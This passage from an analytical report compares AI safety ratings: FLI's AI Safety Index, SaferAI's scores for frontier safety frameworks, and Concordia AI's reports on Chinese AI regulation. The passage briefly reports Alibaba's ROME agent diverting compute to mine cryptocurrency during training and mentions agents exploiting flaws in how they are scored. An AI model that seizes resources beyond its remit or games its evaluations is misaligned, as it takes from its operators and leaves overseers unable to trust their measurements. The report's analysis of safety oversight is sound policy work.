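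The Chinese companies and Mistral avoided this criticism because they had not published any frameworks that they could weaken. Z.ai and Mistral promised in the Seoul commitments to hold back a model in extreme cases, but neither has published thresholds for when the promise applies.

### What reviewers said about the other companies

Reviewers found that xAI's framework sets thresholds but, in one reviewer's words, "lacks a defined decision-making authority" to act on them. It also has no advisory, audit or oversight body. The framework doesn't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds are in effect not binding. Reviewers found related weaknesses at the leading companies. For example, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

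Reviewers considered Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk. They said its leaders consistently played down the danger and offered no strategy for controlling advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company argued that its customers can build safety controls to suit their needs, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

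Mistral's criticism is fair for some of the evidence. One indicator covers protection against harmful retraining, which a company can hardly guarantee for an open-weight model. But the privacy indicator counts downloadable weights in a company's favour, because customers can run the model on their own machines. A developer that releases its weights can also still test for dangerous capabilities, publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai releases the weights of its flagship model too, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

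The panel criticized the Chinese companies mainly for publishing no frameworks of their own and relying on the government to decide what safety requires. Reviewers called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations in identical words, so these remarks describe a national pattern more than differences between the companies. Elsewhere, it describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits Alibaba with unexpectedly good benchmark results, but lists no progress for DeepSeek. It also lists none for xAI or Mistral.

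A Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content, so all three Chinese companies get credit in the grading sheets for marking AI-generated text. Google DeepMind is the only Western company with a comparable entry. But according to the sheets, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks, so a company that does only what the rules require need not test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. This supports the reviewers' criticism, although the institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators expect different things.

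### Changes since 2025

The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
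| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | |

Since winter, the average score has fallen from 1.87 to 1.78 for American developers and from 1.04 to 0.74 for Chinese developers. The three leaders' overall grades barely changed, but their domain grades shifted more. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment. Anthropic offset this with higher grades in four other domains.

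Meta was the only company to improve, rising from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller framework in April 2026 and had several outside firms test Muse Spark before it was widely used inside the company. Its grades rose in four domains and fell in Current Harms. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, with lower grades in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing. It had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

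DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. Its safety practices may not have changed as much. In the Risk Assessment domain, reviewers grade each company's flagship model, so a company can lose credit if it releases a new model with less documentation than the old one. The review panel also changed. Reviewers first received a summary of Chinese rules for the winter edition, which may have helped Chinese companies. The summary remained in the 2026 edition, so it can't explain the later fall.

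Most of the Chinese developers' decline came from the domains that depend on documents. In Risk Assessment, Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F, and Alibaba and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. All three also fell in Governance and Information Sharing. But in Current Harms, Z.ai rose from a D to a C- and Alibaba from a D+ to a C-, although two added indicators make that comparison less exact.

### A global problem or a regional one

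The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company from each region failed. The headline of an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), also describes the shortfall as global, though the story's summary mentions that an American laboratory came first.

The three failing grades are weak evidence for this claim. They went to one of the five American companies, one of the three Chinese companies and the only European company. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored less than 0.2 above the line between a D- and an F, so a slightly harsher panel could have failed all three Chinese companies.

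The low grades at the top are better evidence because the reviewers graded against absolute standards, and even the best company received only a C+ overall and a D+ for Existential Safety. If the reviewers' standards are right, no region has a company with adequate safety practices, though practices could still be worse in some regions than in others.

In its coverage of the winter 2025 edition, The Independent reported that American companies had the best marks and Chinese companies the lowest overall grades. The top three were American and the bottom two Chinese, but Z.ai, a Chinese company, scored slightly higher than Meta. The description fits the 2026 results less well, since Mistral now comes last and xAI trails two Chinese companies. The headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, listed both American and Chinese companies (Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) as having some of the worst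 grades.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have scores that support the claim that American companies lead. No American company scored close to the American average of 1.78. The nearest were Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. Knowing only that a developer is American is therefore not enough to predict whether it got a C or an F.

The index also can't show whether the leaders' higher scores have anything to do with being American. The Future of Life Institute counts these three companies and Meta among those "racing hardest toward the capability frontier". Companies with more capable models have more dangerous capabilities to test for, and probably more money and staff to do it. The index covers only nine companies, and none of those four is Chinese or European, so it can't separate the effect of country from that of capability.

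## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks make up a sixth of a company's grade in the AI Safety Index, which borrows SaferAI's criteria for that part. SaferAI now rates only these frameworks, but it covers more companies than the Index does, including several well behind the frontier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit, nine of which are American. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%.

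### The standard and the criteria

SaferAI bases its standard on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have managed serious risks for decades. In an earlier paper, SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos and several co-authors adapted those industries' practices to AI. Stelling and colleagues then turned that work into 65 criteria. They call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

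Older industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies can't count on this, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible, so they need to specify their safeguards before the dangers appear. That is a good reason to specify safeguards early, but it also means that AI companies have much less experience to draw on than airlines do. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement of risk.

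The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the score:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the steps by which each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept (its risk tolerance), and which thresholds tell it that a model is getting close. SaferAI wants these thresholds in pairs. For example, if a model passes a certain test of hacking skill, then attempts to get around its refusals must succeed less than 1% of the time.
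- **Risk treatment:** security for the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and checks that all of these keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the company reports.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 10% for a bare mention. Higher scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and, for an exemplary treatment, 100%. A framework scores lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". For some criteria, there are two ways to get full marks. For example, a company can evaluate its models thoroughly itself or have outsiders do it.

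One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked everything for consistency. With twelve companies and 65 criteria, this produced 780 scores. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with a reason, a suggested improvement and quotations from the frameworks. A company that disagrees with a score can see which sentences it was based on. Companies cannot do this with the Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

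### From a sentence to a score

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk it covers. xAI's framework describes the catastrophic misuse it covers as causing "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". It sets no such limit for loss of control, so SaferAI gave xAI 50%. Meta got 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to severe harm without defining it.

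Two stricter criteria also require probabilities. For instance, a company could say that it accepts less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. xAI scored 0% on both criteria. The three criteria for defining a tolerance count equally, so xAI's average is 17%. It also scored 0% for explaining how it chose the tolerance, which counts for a fifth of this part and lowers its score for the part to 13%.

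This part makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension. xAI did better on the rest and scored 21% for the dimension, which makes up a quarter of its overall score. After all these weightings, the original 50% adds about 1.2 points to xAI's total of 16%. A single sentence in a framework therefore can't change the total much, however important the promise is.

### The scores

| Company | Country | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
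|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | US | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | UAE | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | US | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | US | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | US | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | US | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | US | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
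| Nvidia | US | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | US | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The American companies scored from 11% to 34% and the other three from 8% to 24%, so the two groups overlap heavily. Closeness to the frontier seems to matter somewhat more than nationality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 25%, against 15% for the other seven. But xAI scored below Microsoft and Amazon, and G42 came third.

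G42's result calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses in a footnote. G42 scored 90% for both its risk committee and its commitment to annual external audits. Both provisions may be excellent, but G42 would also have had a good idea of what SaferAI was looking for.

Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, which gave nearly three pages of detail, including its encryption standards, scored 74% on securing model weights, while xAI and Naver scored 0%. Nvidia scored 75% for building risk awareness into its engineers' daily work. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these companies, or that companies with less dangerous models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody is pressing them to follow through.

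None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. OpenAI's first framework had promised a dedicated workstream for this, but its current one scored 0%. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies are doing or hope to do. Most companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, but Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%.

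Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. SaferAI's website put this figure at 53% when Anthropic's score was 35%, according to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. The combined best practices would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

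The 28% looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score for risk analysis, even though Meta and Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI on several criteria. Applying the paper's weights to the best scores in its appendix gives about 39% for risk analysis, which would raise the overall figure to about 54%. Risk analysis would still have the lowest ceiling of the four dimensions. But the gap between its ceiling and the median would be 22 points instead of 11, so more of the weakness would come from companies not adopting methods their competitors already use.

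The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In the main text, OpenAI leads Meta on risk analysis by 28% to 27%, but in the appendix Meta leads by 30% to 25%. The appendix probably contains some older scores. The overall scores differ by no more than a point between the tables, but that is as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind, so neither pair has a clear order.

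### Earlier rounds and later versions

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything the companies had made public, including model cards and research papers. The second round, in July 2025, rated their frameworks against 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell between the two rounds, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

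A fall would not be surprising even if neither company had changed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which counted in 2024 but not in 2025. Campos said in 2025 that the company had done some good research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Stelling and colleagues defend the switch by saying that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a model card may record something a company did only once. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish more. They do not separate the effect of the new method from any change in the companies, so the falls are not evidence that either company became less careful.

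Later scores are easier to compare because SaferAI kept the method fixed. Between the July 2025 ratings and those in the paper, Anthropic fell from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21%, and xAI from 18% to 16%. OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

Although these scores moved little, some of the frameworks changed substantially. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the August version, it dropped the first commitment and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. In September, Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils responsible for its framework with an "appropriate governance function". It also made several danger thresholds vaguer and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. These changes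 lowered its score on several criteria, but its total stayed the same, presumably because it gained on others. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas of risk that SaferAI looks for.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which does not report the new scores. By June, three of the five leading developers had replaced the documents that Stelling and colleagues rated:

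| Company | Framework rated in the paper | Framework in force on 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 |
| xAI | August 2025 | The same |

The paper's scores for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta therefore apply to older versions of their frameworks. The biggest known change is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and Anthropic would fall behind if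 it slowed down alone. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes.

Anthropic abandoned one of its central promises, to stop when safeguards fall short, but this would barely change its total score from SaferAI. Such a policy counts for just over 3% of the overall score, and Anthropic had received 50% on it, so losing all of that would lower its total by 1.6 points. That would be enough to put OpenAI first if nothing else changed, but a reader who saw only the percentages could not tell that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

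### Companies without a framework

None of the twelve companies is Chinese, and Mistral, the only European candidate, is also missing. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral as of 3 June 2026. Its index does not cover MiniMax, 01.AI, Moonshot or the other Chinese developers.

On SaferAI's scale, 0% means that a framework doesn't address a subject, so the score doesn't suit these companies, which have no framework. Scoring them 0% would place them just below Cohere, which scored 8%. Cohere's framework at least gives outsiders reasoning they can dispute. For example, it leaves out the risk of models copying themselves on the grounds that the studies behind that worry are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A company without a framework may have the same reason, a better one or none, and it may run careful tests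 or none.

Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke a promise by not publishing a safety framework. It is fair to hold that against them, but it doesn't measure how they manage risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made that promise. They signed the parallel Chinese commitments, which call for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and assess how their systems might be abused in frontier fields. China also has a voluntary standard for judging how well an organisation monitors and responds to AI risks. A Chinese developer that followed it could have internal documents covering much of what SaferAI looks for. Rating the shared commitments instead would give every signatory the same score.

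SaferAI's median score of 18% is also affected by the missing companies, since it covers only developers that had published a framework. A company that publishes a poor framework gets a poor score, while one that publishes nothing doesn't appear in the table. The Index is much harsher on companies without a framework, which got an F or a D- in that domain.

### Promises and practice

The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that a company can write an excellent framework and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The framework's draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) likewise found that companies'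 implementation of their frameworks can be mixed. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The ratings can also understate a careful company's safety practices if it keeps its public document short. And even if a company follows its framework exactly, the framework itself may be wrong. For instance, SaferAI checks whether a framework sets a danger threshold, but can't tell whether the threshold is so high that the model would become dangerous long before reaching it.

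Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score probably means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. They also point out that these documents now have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million if a large developer violates its own framework, and New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar requirements. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

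This is a good reason to read the frameworks closely, but it does not make them reliable evidence of what developers do. A million dollars is a small sum for the largest developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A company can hardly violate a promise that it "may consider" doing something, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI's scores encourage firmer wording, but the only reward they offer is publicity.

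The document SaferAI rated for Anthropic may not be the one that binds the company. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had both a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, whose harm thresholds match those in the new state laws. SaferAI rated the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators enforce only the Frontier Compliance Framework, the legal argument does little to support Anthropic's score.

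### Other ways to judge a framework

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a grading rubric for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. They did not apply it to any company, so there is no ranking to compare with SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues argue that such broad criteria don't specify what a company would have to do to earn a good grade. They expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but did not test this. A grader using a broad rubric might catch a badly chosen threshold that a checklist would pass.

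eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI to varying degrees. The assessment called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and managing models after release. eWeek's account of the assessment does not rank the four companies, so it neither supports nor contradicts SaferAI's ranking.

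On frameworks alone, the Index's reviewers and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five leading developers. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index puts Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, which looked at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and covers monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind more often leaves itself the choice of whether to act.

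## Concordia AI's reports on the state of AI safety in China

SaferAI could not rate any Chinese developer because none had published a safety framework, and the Index marked the three Chinese companies down partly for the same reason. Neither result shows what Chinese law requires of those companies, or what they do without publishing it. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover both. The reports, published in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026, describe the whole country, including its regulations, research, diplomacy and companies, and give no grades.

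### What the reports cover

The first edition was about 160 pages. Its summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), says that foreigners have a limited understanding of what China thinks and does about AI safety. Concordia's staff told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that Chinese experts follow European AI law and OpenAI's safety research daily, while foreign experts often know very little about Chinese work.

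The Spring 2024 edition has sections on technical research, international and domestic governance, lab and industry practices, expert views and public opinion. Concordia AI limited it to risks from the most capable general-purpose models and from specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It excluded military weapons and most of what English speakers call security, such as protecting a model's weights.

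Safety and security are hard to separate in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a leak of customer records or a chatbot that criticises the government. Concordia translates the word as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Anyone who counts Chinese statements about AI *anquan* without separating these meanings will overestimate how many concern severe risks.

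To measure research, Concordia built a database of papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The database included only papers about large models or AI for science, so it left out many safety papers on smaller models. Concordia also listed "key research groups". A group qualified in 2024 if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on three or more papers in the database.

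The 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), and the earlier ones from the Spring 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report.

| Period | Safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 (average) | 13 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 (average) | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 (one month) | |
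| April 2026 | 57 (one month) | 28 |

The number of papers has clearly grown, but the figures are too rough to establish a fourfold rise in two years. The older figures are averages over several months, while the newer ones are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet. The count also doesn't show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole. The number of groups is even harder to compare over time. It fell from 13 to 11 in 2024 because Concordia had tightened its criteria for inclusion, and the later figure of 28 is comparable with the 11 only if those criteria then stayed the same.

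These figures provide little information about the developers, because 20 of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab alone co-authored roughly one paper in ten. A university can publish excellent work on deception in language models without any company using it. Companies also do some research of their own. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was among the key groups in 2024, for work that included making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

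Concordia AI's newsletter has more recent information about the companies. In September and October 2026, it reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do to help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from exploiting flaws in how they are scored. These reports are more specific than anything in the Index's entries for DeepSeek, and they suggest that some Chinese developers now work on severe risks. However, they cover only a few examples from an industry with at least nine leading companies.

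### What a developer must do before release

China has no general AI law. Its binding rules cover particular kinds of AI, including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia's 2024 report, that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, administers most of these rules.

For chatbots, the main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services of July 2023. Before offering a service that can influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file the assessment with the local branch of the CAC, along with material such as its test questions and blocked keywords. Officials review the filing and test the model before the national regulator accepts it. Concordia AI wrote in its review of 2024 that the process resembles a licensing regime and tests for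 content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should contain and came into force on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would struggle to show the regulator that its service was secure. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights.

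An earlier technical document, which became the basis for the standard, required the company to prepare one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model passed if it refused at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second threshold stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. In this respect the Chinese test is better designed than a benchmark that only counts refusals.

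Separately, since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, as the lack of a "T" in its name indicates.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer regulators to China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't apply, the regulator can issue a warning, order the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A company may also have to pay damages. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, but expects more care from providers of more autonomous systems.

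Regulators do enforce rules of this kind. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a regulation on AI companions that five agencies issued in April and that took effect on 15 July. Any platform whose companion chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must now submit a security assessment to the local CAC. Before the deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew the feature that let users create such chatbots, and the Shanghai regulator shut down 14,000 companion chatbots, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

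The Interim Measures have a large gap. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt technology that a company develops but does not offer there, so a model that it uses only internally needs no filing. Alibaba's ROME agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training, a stage that the filing process does not cover.

### What the public gets to see

The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, and an app must display the name and filing number of its model. Outsiders can therefore confirm that a chatbot has passed, but only the company and the regulator can see its score, the questions and any problems that officials found.

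A second set of tests comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Participation is voluntary. In the 2026 round, companies registered their models and CAICT planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT has kept most models anonymous in its reported results, which show how the industry did overall but seldom identify how a particular company did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in one such round most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, a result that raters could not use to score individual companies.

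In July 2026 the authorities also began building a state-led safety benchmark for large models. It addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

The companies could publish their own safety results but mostly don't. China Economic Review reports that 3.6% of Chinese models have a published safety result. Every major public chatbot in China has gone through a security assessment, so many more results must exist than the public has seen. Most of them probably concern political content, discrimination and privacy, because the standard covers those subjects.

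### Catastrophic risks and Framework 3.0

Concordia AI's newsletters support the Index's finding that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. New guidelines on responding to AI emergencies did not explicitly address frontier risks either.

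These risks have come up repeatedly in non-binding documents. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued the technical document that GB/T 45654 is based on. It advised providers to pay close attention to deception, self-replication, self-modification and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Ng noted that the document set no concrete tests for these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, left the risks out.

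TC260 included many of the same dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 a year later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. Its examples include hallucinations, carbon emissions, the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI self-awareness. It recommends measures such as kill switches, adversarial training and shared risk databases, and gives more than thirty instructions for the different stages of a model's life.

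Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released it quietly while rejecting a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development in cooperation with China. Earlier that month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

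Like its predecessors, Framework 3.0 is guidance from a standards committee, and developers are not legally required to follow it. Its importance depends on what TC260 does next, because the committee uses the framework to plan its standards. In January 2025, for example, TC260 listed 24 current and future standards to carry out version 1.0. The plans covered loss of control and included a guide to building guardrails, although it was unclear whether anyone was working on the guide, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

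China could come to require tests for biological or cyber misuse without passing a new law. A framework can lead to a standard, which the CAC can then expect companies to meet when they file. Ng argued in 2024 that because the filing system already exists, regulators who became worried about biological weapons could ask companies to include them in their assessments. More than two years later, regulators can still do so, but GB/T 45654, which has since taken effect, focuses mainly on other issues.

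### The industry's own promises

The AI Safety Commitments of 24 December 2024 are the Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments. They came from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. The seventeen signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments.

The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by attacking them), and protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised to become more transparent, allow outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. This difference affects the ratings a great deal, because a company can keep every Chinese promise without ever saying which capabilities would make it stop, and both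 SaferAI's method and the Index's domain on frameworks assess whether it has done so.

Few Chinese companies signed in Seoul, but lack of interest may not be the reason, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. The drafters of the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies before the summit. The Carnegie Endowment describes both sets of commitments as industry self-regulation, and neither carries a penalty.

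CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for evaluations, so that it could compile good practices. It pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. Concordia took this as a sign of serious intent.

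There is little public evidence of what the signatories then did. The Index credited Z.ai and Alibaba with having safety teams. The clearest case of outside oversight is DeepSeek, which paid Concordia to test a version of its V4 model for severe risks and allowed it to publish the findings in November 2026. Transparency is the weakest area, because few models have published results. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had still not published a framework eighteen months after signing, although CAICT had held up OpenAI's and Anthropic's as examples.

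The signatories were more active in writing the official rules. Ten of the seventeen had input into GB/T 45654, according to China Media Project. This can be read as engagement, or as companies helping to write the standard they would have to meet. Chinese companies also helped draft two international standards on testing the security of generative AI, published in April 2024. Employees of Ant Group, a financial technology company, wrote most of one of them.

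### A Chinese framework for frontier risks

One Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, resembles a Western safety framework. Shanghai AI Lab published it with Concordia in July 2025. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems.

The process has six parts, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses its model, compares the results with the thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for this work. Each risk has a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and a "red line", which marks a danger that the developer should not accept. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If it is between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict who can use the model. If it is beyond the red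 line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

The Chinese industry commitments lack this element, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul. The framework also covers the possibility that humans lose control of a system, which GB/T 45654 does not emphasise. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in a separate analysis published at the same time.

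Shanghai AI Lab, however, is a state-backed institute. It trains its own models, called InternLM, but none of the raters treats it as a leading commercial developer. Its framework shows that Chinese researchers can write such a document and that the state does not object to one, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

### What American and European laws make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar publication requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report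 an incident. The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, including Chinese companies, to publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the law's term for large-scale dangers, but most of the evidence of this goes to the EU's AI Office. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice give the office a full framework and a report on each such model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks.

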